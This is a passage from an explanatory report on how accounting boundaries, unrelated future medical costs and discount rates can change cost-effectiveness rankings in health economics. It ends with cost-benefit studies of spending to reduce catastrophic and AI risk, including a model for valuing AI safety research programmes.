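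Perry-Duxbury and colleagues could not say whether the extra costs would have changed any of NICE's decisions, because NICE considers more than cost-effectiveness. Under a strict threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the heart valve passes only if the analyst leaves out unrelated care. At any threshold in NICE's present range of £25,000 to £35,000, the valve passes and the two cancer drugs fail, whether or not unrelated care is counted. The order of the three treatments doesn't change either, because the gap between the heart valve and the cancer drugs is much larger than any of the added costs.

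A ranking is more likely to change when one treatment prolongs life and its rival, like treatment B, does not. Perry-Duxbury and colleagues estimated that if an average person's life were saved at no cost, their later care would cost about £1,300 per QALY for a newborn and £8,000 for an 80-year-old. So a treatment that saves average 80-year-olds would fall behind one that only improves quality of life if its original lead was less than £8,000 per QALY. The figure for newborns is lower because most of their expensive years are so far away that discounting makes them count for little, which should ease fears that this method penalises treatments for children.

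These English and Welsh figures leave out long-term care such as nursing homes, so the true costs for older patients are higher. Including long-term care might reverse some close rankings that these estimates leave unchanged.

### Differences between five countries

Mokri and colleagues, whose Dutch and British figures set the scale of the worked example, made similar estimates for Germany, Spain and Greece. These again assume that preventing the death costs nothing. The table shows the amount added to the cost per QALY, first for medical care alone and then for medical care plus the survivor's other consumption, such as food, rent and transport.

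| Country | Medical care, age 25 | Medical care, age 75 | All consumption, age 25 | All consumption, age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | €5,200 | €22,200 | €16,200 | €34,800 |
| Germany | €3,600 | €14,500 | €17,300 | €32,400 |
| United Kingdom | €3,200 | €10,100 | €17,100 | €25,200 |
| Spain | €2,300 | €4,900 | €13,900 | €20,500 |
| Greece | €500 | €1,000 | €8,800 | €10,600 |

Medical costs rise with age everywhere, but at age 75 the Dutch figure is 22 times the Greek one. Much of that gap arises because the Greek data cover only hospital inpatients, while the Dutch data include general practice, medicines and long-term care. Greek and Spanish patients also pay for much of their own care, and Mokri and colleagues suspect that these payments are missing from both the medical and the household figures. An analyst who compared a treatment's Dutch results with a rival's Greek results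 could easily get a reversed ranking only because the two countries' data count different costs.

Counting only medical costs makes saving lives look most expensive for the old, but adding other consumption without subtracting earnings makes it look expensive at every age. For a 25-year-old in Britain, including other consumption raises the charge from €3,200 to €17,100, more than half of many official thresholds. Subtracting the survivor's earnings could more than offset these costs at that age.

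### When a wider boundary changes little

Counting more costs can leave a treatment's cost-effectiveness ratio nearly unchanged, even when the treatment prolongs life. In *Which Costs Matter?*, Lomas, Asaria and colleagues (2018) used the records of 94,966 English patients with stable heart disease to model a hypothetical drug. The drug costs £250 a year and cuts the risk of events such as heart attacks and strokes by a fifth. Over 20 years, it adds an average of 0.084 QALYs per patient.

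The drug costs £28,626 per QALY if the analyst counts only care for coronary heart disease (disease of the arteries that supply the heart). Also counting care for strokes and other cardiovascular diseases lowers the figure to £28,395, because the drug prevents some strokes. Counting all health care raises it to £29,485. The highest figure is less than 4% above the lowest, and the drug passes a £30,000 threshold in all three cases.

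The effects are small because they partly cancel out. Preventing a stroke also prevents some of the other care that a stroke leads to, so counting more costs makes the drug look cheaper in years that patients would have lived anyway. In the years the drug adds, counting more costs makes it look more expensive. Over a short horizon the savings dominate, so the drug looks better when the analyst counts everything, but after 20 years the added years dominate and it looks worse. Lomas and colleagues could not separate the two effects exactly, but their results clearly show the direction changing with the horizon.

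Confidence in the decision changed more than the ratio did. The researchers ran the model 999 times with different plausible inputs. At £30,000 per QALY, the drug was good value in 70% of runs with coronary costs only, 73% with all cardiovascular costs and 56% with all health costs. Counting all health costs brought the average closer to the threshold and made costs more variable. A health service might still buy the drug, but it would have more reason to pay for a trial first.

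*Considering the societal perspective in economic evaluations* (Duevel, Hasemann and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence on widening the boundary in a different direction. It covers 53 articles on depression, containing 92 evaluations. Each evaluation reported results both with health care costs alone and with a wider set that included lost work, unpaid care by relatives, or both. Using the wider set changed whether the intervention was cost-effective at the chosen threshold in only nine of the 92 evaluations. Five interventions became cost-effective and four stopped being so.

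Costs often changed a lot without changing the conclusion. Several treatments that were good value on health costs alone saved money once the analysts also counted patients' return to work, but a health service would have funded them anyway. One of the four that failed was a programme of family meetings to prevent depression among people caring for relatives with dementia. Its health gain was very small and unpaid care was by far its largest cost, so a difference in the cost of unpaid care was enough to decide the result.

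This review is weak evidence about gained years of life, though. It covered lost work and unpaid care rather than survivors' later medical bills, and 38 of the 53 articles used horizons of a year or less. Only three articles included costs due to suicide. A depression treatment that prevented suicides would bring decades of later costs and earnings, almost all outside a one-year horizon.

### A drug that fails even when it is free

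The statin for dialysis patients failed the cost-effectiveness test even at a price of zero, which seems absurd. Lomas and colleagues note that some economists treat the possibility of such results as a reason to exclude unrelated costs.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a free drug adds one year of life, which the patient lives at quality weight q while needing care that costs c. Its net benefit is

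threshold × q − c

This is negative whenever c ÷ q exceeds the threshold. For the dialysis patient, c ÷ q is about £58,000. Cutting the price can't help, because it is already zero and the whole cost comes from the care that keeps the patient alive. A drug that made dialysis more comfortable without prolonging life could pass the same test even at a high price.

Ordinary unrelated care seldom costs enough to cause this. For an average 80-year-old in England, it costs £8,000 per QALY, far below NICE's threshold, so a free drug for that person would pass easily. Among the medical figures from the five countries, only the Dutch figure for 75-year-olds (€22,200) exceeds the bottom of its country's threshold range (€20,000).

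Dialysis is also a poor example of an unrelated cost. If a drug keeps patients alive by treating kidney failure or its complications, dialysis is care for the same condition, and NICE's rule already counts it. Leaving out the cost of treating broken legs and dementia would not make the drug cost-effective. The same problem arises when doctors add a new cancer drug to an expensive older one that patients take for as long as they live. The new drug's benefits then have to justify the cost of extra months on the older drug as well as the new drug's own price. Dialysis is harder to classify when the drug is a statin given to kidney patients, since the statin treats the heart. Whether dialysis counts as a related cost again depends on the analyst's judgement.

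NICE's manual lets committees consider a second analysis, alongside the standard one, when a treatment prolongs the lives of people whose existing care is very expensive. The second analysis leaves out the cost of that care. This gives committees discretion in a few hard cases without changing the rule for other treatments.

### What official guidelines require

Most national guidelines, including NICE's and China's (updated in 2020), exclude unrelated medical costs. The Netherlands requires analysts to include them, and Dutch researchers have built a calculator that estimates them by age, sex and disease. In 2022, Mokri and colleagues counted only the Dutch and American guidelines as recommending or requiring inclusion, while Lomas and colleagues also mention a Swedish one.

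Not all recent guideline changes have broadened the costs and effects that are counted. *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal* (2026) describes a new guide that calls for a lifetime horizon but counts only costs to the national health service. The guide excludes the cost of unrelated care in the years a treatment adds, as well as effects on families and unpaid carers. An older Portuguese guideline had recommended both a societal and a payer perspective. Like NICE's rules, the new guide therefore counts all of the added years but only part of the care patients receive in them.

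A rule that counts only related costs also leaves analysts a lot of freedom to decide which costs are related. Lomas and colleagues looked at 19 evaluations of treatments for heart attacks. Five counted only coronary care, eight counted all cardiovascular care, and six counted all health care. Each group could defend its choice, but a reader who ranked the treatments by their published ratios would be comparing different sets of costs.

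Guidelines also differ on perspective. The study behind the *Consensus-based cross-European recommendations for the identification, measurement and valuation of costs* compared 18 of them. Six recommended a societal perspective, six a health care perspective and six both. The study's summary of the costs each guideline recommends including lists future costs as a separate category only for Denmark.

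Even the names of the perspectives can be misleading. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018* reviewed 45 national guidelines and found that some recommended a health care sector perspective but called for only the payer's costs. It reclassified these guidelines because that perspective would also include what patients pay themselves.

The expert panel behind the European recommendations needed 67% agreement to decide whether to include unrelated medical costs. Support for inclusion was 53% in the first round, and the panel split evenly in the second, so the question went to the steering committee, whose four members all chose inclusion. Calling this a European consensus would overstate the agreement, especially as only 26 of the 110 invited experts took part in any round.

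The panel was much clearer about survivors' food, clothes and housing. In the second round, only 19% wanted to include them, although 88% had chosen a societal perspective, which by Meltzer's argument should include these costs. The experts evidently wanted to count costs across all of society without treating everything survivors consume as a cost of the treatment.

The fullest rules come from the United States. In 2016, the Second Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine, an expert group, asked every study to report two reference cases, which are standard analyses that let readers compare results across studies. One takes the perspective of the health care sector and the other that of society. Both include related and unrelated medical costs in added years of life, whether an insurer or the patient pays. The societal case also includes patients' time, unpaid care, work, survivors'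 non-medical consumption, and effects on areas such as education, housing and the courts.

The Panel also asks for an impact inventory, a table with a row for each kind of effect and a column for each reference case. The analyst marks which effects the study counted and notes the source of the evidence. *Consolidated health economic evaluation reporting* (Husereau, 2022) cites this table and the advice on added years among the reasons for updating CHEERS, a widely used checklist for reporting economic evaluations.

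In the worked example, the inventory would have one row for treatment A's £15,000 of later care and another for the survivor's £8,000 of work. An analyst who counted the care but not the work would have to leave the second row blank, and readers could check whether filling it in might put A ahead again. The inventory won't have a figure for an effect that nobody has measured, and it will miss any effect the analyst doesn't think of. But it doesn't require agreement on where the boundary should be, because readers who prefer a narrower one can ignore some of the rows.

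The choice of guideline can decide whether a treatment counts as cost-effective. Mokri and colleagues added unrelated costs to a Dutch evaluation of sacubitril/valsartan, a heart failure drug, in patients aged 65. The drug cost €19,200 per QALY without those costs and about €43,000 with both medical care and other consumption included. If medical care makes up the same share of the added costs as in their general estimates for that age, including it alone gives about €32,000. An analyst would therefore report roughly €19,200 under NICE's rule, €32,000 under the Dutch rule, and €43,000 under the American societal case, assuming that the patients have retired. Dutch thresholds range from €20,000 to €80,000 per QALY. The drug passes only under NICE's rule at €20,000, under NICE's and the Dutch rules at €40,000, and under all three at €80,000.

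## How do the cut-off date and the discount rate reverse a ranking?

Sacubitril/valsartan has costs and benefits spread over many years, like any treatment that prolongs life. Before adding them up, an analyst has to decide how much an effect in year 20 counts compared with the same effect today. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for UK government departments, uses the standard method, which converts every effect into a present value:

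present value = sum, over years t = 0 to T, of (Bₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Bₜ and Cₜ are the expected benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and T is the time horizon. At a rate of 3.5%, £100 in year 20 has a present value of about £50. The amounts already exclude inflation, so discounting does not correct for rising prices.

### Two ways to reverse the same ranking

Suppose option X yields 10 units of benefit in year 2 and option Y yields 20 units in year 20. Both cost the same today.

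| Discount rate | Present value of X | Present value of Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 20.0 | Y |
| 3% | 9.4 | 11.1 | Y |
| 3.9% | 9.3 | 9.3 | Tie |
| 7% | 8.7 | 5.2 | X |

Y yields twice as much as X but 18 years later, so they tie at the discount rate r that halves a benefit's value over 18 years. Solving (1 + r)¹⁸ = 2 gives a switching value of about 3.9%.

If the analyst stops counting in year 10, X wins at any rate, even zero, because none of Y's benefit is counted. In effect, a cut-off is a discount rate that jumps to infinity. To see why, let the rate differ from year to year. The weight on a benefit in year t is then

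1 ÷ [(1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × … × (1 + rₜ)]

A ten-year horizon has the same effect as leaving the first ten annual discount rates unchanged and making the eleventh, r₁₁, infinite, so every benefit after year 10 gets zero weight. At a 3.5% discount rate, a benefit in year 10 keeps 71% of its value. The same benefit in year 11 would keep 68% without the cut-off, but the cut-off reduces it to zero. Few reasons for discounting could justify such a jump, since neither people's impatience nor their wealth suddenly becomes infinite in year 11.

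A higher discount rate does not always favour the option that pays off sooner. Suppose a project costs 4 units now, yields 13 in year 10 and costs another 10 in year 20, perhaps to dismantle a plant. It is worth doing only at rates between about 2.3% and 7.2%. Below that range the discounted final cost is too large, and above it the benefit comes too late to cover the first cost. If the analyst stops counting in year 15, the final cost is left out and the project is worth doing at any rate up to about 12.5%. A treatment that prolongs life can have the same pattern, with the cost of treatment first, the health benefit later and the cost of unrelated care last. Testing one low rate and one high rate may therefore miss a reversal in between.

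### Reasons for discounting

Until October 2026, HM Treasury's standard 3.5% discount rate consisted of 0.5 percentage points for impatience, 2 for growing wealth and 1 for catastrophic risk.

Impatience, or pure time preference, means wanting a benefit sooner just because it is sooner. People may reasonably apply it to their own lives, but it is harder to defend when someone else has to wait. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, concluded that impatience was not ethically defensible where a decision moves a lot of wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. HM Treasury therefore asked analysts to repeat any appraisal longer than 50 years with impatience left out. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends replacing that second calculation with a year-by-year display of the undiscounted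 benefits, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

Growing wealth is a reason to discount future money, because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. HM Treasury assumed that consumption per person grows by 2% a year and that doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to them. After 20 years, people would consume 49% more, so an extra pound would be worth about two-thirds as much. HM Treasury did not apply this to health, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. It therefore discounted health effects at only 1.5%.

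A third reason for discounting is the return on other uses of the money. £100 invested at 3% above inflation becomes £181 in 20 years, so a project that turns £100 into £150 over the same period is a poor use of it, however patient the investor. Basing the rate on this return is an alternative to basing it on impatience and growing wealth, so an analyst should not add them together. Until 2003, the UK government based its rate on HM Treasury's estimate of private returns. Freeman and Groom calculated a rate of 1.875% from the effects on people's welfare and found that inflation-linked government bonds were yielding slightly over 2%. They settled on 2% before any allowance for risk.

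Investment returns are a weaker reason for discounting health than for discounting money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion from November 2026, Hayden Holmes points out that people can't save or trade health as they do money. Holmes adds that many would accept slightly worse health now in exchange for better health later. But a health service can move money between years and buy health with it, which makes it hard to keep different discount rates for costs and health.

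### Counting the risk of catastrophe once

The remaining reason to discount future benefits is that there may be nobody left to receive them. HM Treasury's one percentage point for catastrophic risk covered unpredictable risks that appraisals don't normally include, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project. If the analyst has already reduced the expected benefits for such a risk, including it in the discount rate would count it twice.

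Suppose a catastrophe that would destroy the benefits of both X and Y has a 1% chance of happening each year if it has not happened yet. The chance of reaching year 20 without it is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so Y's expected benefit falls from 20 units to 16.4. X's falls from 10 to 9.8. Discounting these figures at 2.5%, the rate for all other reasons, leaves Y worth 10.0 and X worth 9.3. An analyst who keeps the full 3.5% counts the catastrophe risk twice and wrongly ranks X first, with 9.1 to Y's 8.2.

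Analysts can make the same mistake with individual deaths. A health model usually multiplies each later year's benefits by the share of patients still alive, so if the discount rate also allows for those patients dying, the same deaths reduce late benefits twice. Freeman and Groom note that the Treasury's one percentage point mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence in unspecified amounts, which makes double counting hard to spot. They would keep the percentage point for a different reason, which is that most public projects tend to deliver their benefits when people are already doing well. They would leave individual mortality out of the rate and account for obsolescence by reducing the expected benefits.

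When an intervention is supposed to reduce the risk, the analyst has to model the risk explicitly. Halving the hazard in the example to 0.5% raises the chance of reaching year 20 from 82% to 90%. An analyst who uses the same risk allowance with and without the intervention will miss this benefit. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe aims to reduce this kind of risk, so its benefits should include its effect on survival. Freeman and Groom also recommend a lower discount rate of 1.5% for projects such as pandemic preparedness, which help most when society is at its worst. The lower rate reflects how much people need the help, which is separate from the chance that they survive to receive it.

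### Costs discounted faster than health

The Treasury's separate rates for money and health lead to a problem that Keeler and Cretin described in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (1983). Suppose a programme costs C and produces H QALYs, and starting it later changes neither number. If it starts after t years, with costs discounted at r_c and health at r_h, its cost-effectiveness ratio becomes

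(C ÷ H) × [(1 + r_h) ÷ (1 + r_c)]ᵗ

When r_c is higher than r_h, the term in square brackets is below one, so each year of waiting lowers the cost per QALY. At rates of 3.5% for costs and 1.5% for health, a programme that costs £30,000 per QALY today would cost £20,300 if the service waited 20 years and £11,300 if it waited 50. An analyst who wanted the lowest cost per QALY would therefore never start the programme. When the two rates are equal, the term equals one and waiting has no effect on the ratio.

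Part of the trouble comes from using a ratio. Using net benefit instead limits the wait, because net benefit shrinks towards zero if the service waits long enough. With a constant threshold of £32,000 per QALY, the £30,000 programme has a net benefit of £2,000 if it starts now and about £10,100 if it starts in 40 years, after which the figure declines. A 40-year wait is still hardly a sensible recommendation. By the same measure, a programme costing less than about £13,800 per QALY should start at once.

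A health service also rarely faces the choice the paradox assumes. It can treat this year's patients and still treat the patients who fall ill in 2046. Waiting would make sense only if the programme could run once, or if the service could save the money and spend it later. Even so, different rates affect comparisons between programmes that start at different times. If two identical programmes started 20 years apart, the later one would have the better ratio and rank first.

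The growing value of health provides a better reason for using two rates. In *Discounting for health effects in cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis* (2001), Gravelle and Smith start from the money value of a QALY. Let it be v today and let it grow at a yearly rate g. The present value of a QALY in year t is then

v × (1 + g)ᵗ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

This is nearly the same as keeping the value at v and discounting QALYs at r − g. If r is 3.5% and g is 2%, QALYs are discounted at about 1.5%. Freeman and Groom accept this equivalence but would include the growth in the benefits, converting each year's health into money and then applying the ordinary discount rate. Either method works, but using both would count the growth twice. The improvement from waiting is then real, because the programme costs the same and produces something people value more.

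Claxton, Paulden and colleagues (2011) examined a health service with a fixed budget in *Discounting and decision making in the economic evaluation of health-care technologies*. To pay for something new, the service gives up other care that costs k per QALY, so spending C in a given year loses C ÷ k QALYs for other patients. Once costs are converted into QALYs, one discount rate is enough. If k stays constant, this is the same as discounting costs and health at the same rate. If k rises by 2% a year from £30,000, spending £30,000 loses one QALY today but only 0.67 in year 20, so costs need a discount rate about two percentage points higher than health.

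Claxton and colleagues found that growth in the value people place on health does not by itself justify different discount rates. This growth raises the value of the QALYs gained and the QALYs lost elsewhere by the same proportion, so it lowers both rates. Their result agrees with Gravelle and Smith's if the budget changes so that the threshold k grows as fast as the value of health. Choosing between equal and different rates therefore requires a forecast of k. NICE's threshold increase in 2026 is poor evidence for such a forecast, since it was a single policy decision.

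### Rates that fall over time

Many governments use lower discount rates for the distant future. Before October, HM Treasury's rates were 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. From 2018 it also limited present-value calculations to 125 years, which is equivalent to an infinite discount rate after that. A benefit in year 125 already counted for less than 3% of its undiscounted value, so this cut-off was much less severe than one in year 10.

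Uncertainty about the right discount rate justifies using a rate that falls over time. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The analyst should average the weights that these rates give, because the weights multiply the benefits. In year 10, the weights are 0.91 and 0.61, and their average corresponds to a single rate of 2.8%. By year 100, the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average weight, which is 0.19 and corresponds to a rate of 1.7%.

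A schedule of falling discount rates can reverse a ranking merely because time passes. Under the old Treasury schedule, the rate between years 40 and 50 is 3%, so a benefit in year 50 must be 13.4 units to match 10 units in year 40. A benefit of 13.8 units in year 50 therefore ranks higher. Thirty years from now, the same two benefits will be 10 and 20 years away. If analysts apply the schedule afresh then, the rate between them will be 3.5%, the later benefit will need to be 14.1 units, and the earlier one will rank higher. Analysts would have reason to change the ranking if they had learned something about growth in the meantime, but not merely because they restarted the schedule.

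### How long is long enough

NICE's rule is that an evaluation should run long enough to capture every important difference between the options. The horizon therefore depends on how long the options differ, even if their effects last longer. If two treatments both affect patients for 40 years but their effects are the same after year five, a five-year horizon is enough to rank them. A lack of long-term data is not a good reason to use a shorter horizon. NICE asks analysts to extend the results beyond the trials and to compare several assumptions about what happens next, including one in which the treatment brings no further benefit after patients stop using it.

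An analyst can check a proposed cut-off by estimating how much it could leave out. If the options differ by at most d a year after year T, then at a constant discount rate the present value of everything omitted is at most

d ÷ [r × (1 + r)ᵀ]

If two options differ by at most £100 a year after year 30, the present value of all those later differences is at most about £1,000 at a discount rate of 3.5% and £4,300 at 1.5%. If the leading option is ahead by more than this limit, later effects cannot change the order. A lower discount rate therefore usually calls for a longer horizon, and lowering the rate while keeping the old cut-off can leave out effects that have become important. The check also requires a limit on the yearly difference, which is much easier to find for a skin cream than for a technology that might change the whole economy.

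### Official rates in late 2026

The UK Treasury and the US government have changed their discount rates since the start of 2025, while NICE has kept its own. The last column of the table compares X with a slightly smaller Y, which yields 18 units instead of 20 in year 20. This version of Y ties with X at a discount rate of about 3.3%.

| Body | Rate in late 2026 | Previous rate | Better option if Y yields 18 |
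|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 3.5% for costs and health | No recent change | X |
| UK Treasury | 3% headline rate | 3.5% until October 2026 | Y |
| US regulatory analysis | 3% and 7% | 2% until January 2025 | Y at 3%, X at 7% |

DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* notes that NICE's 2026 reforms raised its threshold but did not change its discount rate. NICE's committees may consider the lower rate of 1.5% only if patients would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, the treatment is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and the benefits are likely to last a very long time. For a treatment that gives someone 40 years in full health, the lower rate raises the present value from 21.4 to 29.9 QALYs. A preventive programme with equally distant benefits could fail to qualify for this rate because its participants are not yet ill enough. The ranking of the two programmes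 might then reverse only because NICE discounted them differently.

The Treasury announced its cut to the discount rate in September, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and included it in the October Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), and promised a review every five years. The new rate raises the weight on a benefit in year 20 by about 10% and on one in year 30 by about 16%. Whether NICE will follow is uncertain. Holmes says in the York Health Economics Consortium discussion that the basis for NICE's rate is unclear.

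US agencies analyse regulations under Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version uses a discount rate of 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption (EDGI, *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). A 2023 revision replaced both with 2%, falling to 1.1% for the very distant future (Bergeson & Campbell). The government rescinded the revision in January 2025 (Cordes 2026) and reinstated the 2003 version. OMB published other discount rates in March 2026, but they do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB 2026).

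The US government also keeps a running total of regulatory costs and savings, discounted at 7% a year. In its guidance *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, OIRA (the office that reviews federal regulations) counts an ongoing cost of $200 million that starts in 2027 as $163 million in 2024 terms. OIRA argues that the rate does not favour costs or savings, because either may come first. That may be true across many regulations, but not for a single decision whose timing is known. If a change saves money today and imposes a cost in 20 years, a 7% rate reduces the cost to about a quarter of its size but does not reduce the saving.

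## Where do cost-benefit studies of AI safety stop counting?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley find that paying now to prevent a later catastrophe is worth the cost, even if the government ignores everyone born after today and uses a 7% discount rate. That rate halves the value of a benefit that arrives in ten years. Other attempts to put numbers on AI safety use very different accounting boundaries. One counts only the working time of researchers, and another counts people who may live more than 500 years from now.

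### Catastrophe prevention under ordinary government rules

US agencies value safety rules by estimating what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's figures for 2021 range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

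Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average. The rest is arithmetic:

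181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The calculation deliberately uses assumptions that are unfavorable to prevention. It takes the lowest official value of life and the highest official discount rate, and assumes the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. With a value of life of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they think is a better estimate, the benefit is about $8 trillion.

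Leaving out people born after 2025 makes little difference. People already alive that year would get about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035, so the benefit to them is about $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

The margin is thinner if the analyst values life-years as health economists do. At $100,000 per QALY, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit of the 0.1-point reduction at about $412 billion. If 80% of that goes to people alive today, their share is about $330 billion, less than the package's $400 billion cost. On these harshest assumptions, leaving out people born later therefore makes the net benefit negative. This reversal is doubtful, because the measures they list cost only about $320 billion in total, and it disappears if the package lowers the risk by 0.5 points.

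AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion of the $320 billion, while biodefence and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater would take nearly $300 billion. At the same value of life and discount rate, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which is a small reduction. But because AI work is such a small share of the spending, the package's overall result can't show whether it would achieve that reduction, or how it ranks against the rest of the package.

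### Why leave out future generations?

Many people who worry about extinction care mostly about the enormous number of people who might otherwise live in the future. Shulman and Thornley call this the longtermist argument and think it justifies too much. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. For example, a government might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sustaining underground colonies. They argue that a democratic government can't base its spending on the longtermist argument because voters would never accept such a policy.

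They also think that sticking to ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lose little, because it already justifies the most effective measures and each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer laboratories halve the first chance and better detection halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, though it doesn't show how quickly they set in. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would remain under each policy.

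The choice of boundary still changes the ranking of some measures. Refuges that would help a small group survive and rebuild would save few of the people alive today, so they rank low if only those people count, but much higher if the analyst includes everyone who could live after a recovery. Preventing nuclear war ranks lower when future people are included, because it saves many lives in the near term but does less to protect the distant future. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only about 0.1%.

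For refuges, Shulman and Thornley propose counting what living people would pay to protect future generations. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Future people then count only as much as present people want them to, which keeps the total within limits that voters might accept.

### How much would the risk justify spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also starts with people alive today, but looks for the best budget size rather than judging a particular list of measures. Jones takes the arrival of advanced AI as given here, whereas an earlier paper of his weighed the growth AI could bring against its dangers.

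The model has one representative person and one dangerous period, usually ten years long. The person divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and survivors face no further risk from it. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. With a 1% risk and an η of only 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so spending almost 2% of GDP would be worthwhile.

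That shortcut treats η as fixed, but it changes as spending grows. In the full model, spending a share s of GDP for T years leaves a risk of

δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and Jones discounts at 1% a year. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

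| Change from the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
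| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

If the danger comes later, yearly spending falls but total spending rises, from about 0.8 years' worth of GDP over five years to 2.0 over twenty. People alive today also lose less in a later catastrophe, because they will have fewer years left to live. Jones uses the example of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, whose remaining life is worth $10 million now but $7.5 million in ten years. Jones counts children born in the meantime only in the last row.

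The best share is above 5% in every row, but it can fall to zero suddenly. With the other inputs at their main values, spending nothing is best once the risk is below about 0.24%. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2% and values of φ from 0 to 1. It was best to spend at least 1% of GDP a year in 65.1% of them and nothing in 33.1%. The best share averaged 8.1%. When the simulations also counted as many future people as are alive now, the proportion in which it was best to spend nothing fell to 15.0%. So in about 18% of the simulations, whether to spend anything depends on whether future people are counted.

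The 65.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has good evidence about how much risk spending a year's GDP would eliminate, so it is not the probability that such spending is justified. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* has a similar weakness. It starts from a 2022 tournament of over 200 forecasters and concludes that even the tournament's low estimates of risk imply high spending, but only if there are cost-effective ways to reduce the risk.

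The two estimates of what governments should spend also differ greatly in size. One percent of US GDP is roughly $280 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's package includes about $1 billion a year for AI. Jones's result supports a large budget only if there are enough useful ways to spend it.

Neither calculation subtracts survivors' later medical care. This omission doesn't change the result in Jones's model, because survivors consume exactly what they earn, so the cost Meltzer would add, later spending minus earnings, is zero. Other people pay for a heart patient's care, but an intervention that saves everyone also saves the workers who pay for survivors' care.

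### A ranking that changed with the discount rate

A national spending target does little to help a charity that trains safety researchers choose which programme to fund. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, built models to inform this choice. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies them to four programmes, using a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY).

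One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at peak productivity. The scientist must work on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems harder to fool with specially designed inputs. Other kinds of work count for more or less. A professor's year is worth ten times a scientist's, and a PhD student's is worth a tenth. For each participant, the model adds up

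working time × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI

over 60 years. It then subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme.

The programmes are the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day course with a scholarship for high school students; MLSS, a summer course on AI safety for undergraduates; a student group at a top university; and stipends for undergraduates who do safety research. The Center compared them with a one-year grant to a scientist and a five-year grant to a PhD student. Both recipients have ten times the average ability and study hidden backdoors in AI models, which the Center considers ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

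| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | The same before adjusting for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | 340 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | 1,000 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | 2,800 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | 18,000 |
| Scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | 200 |
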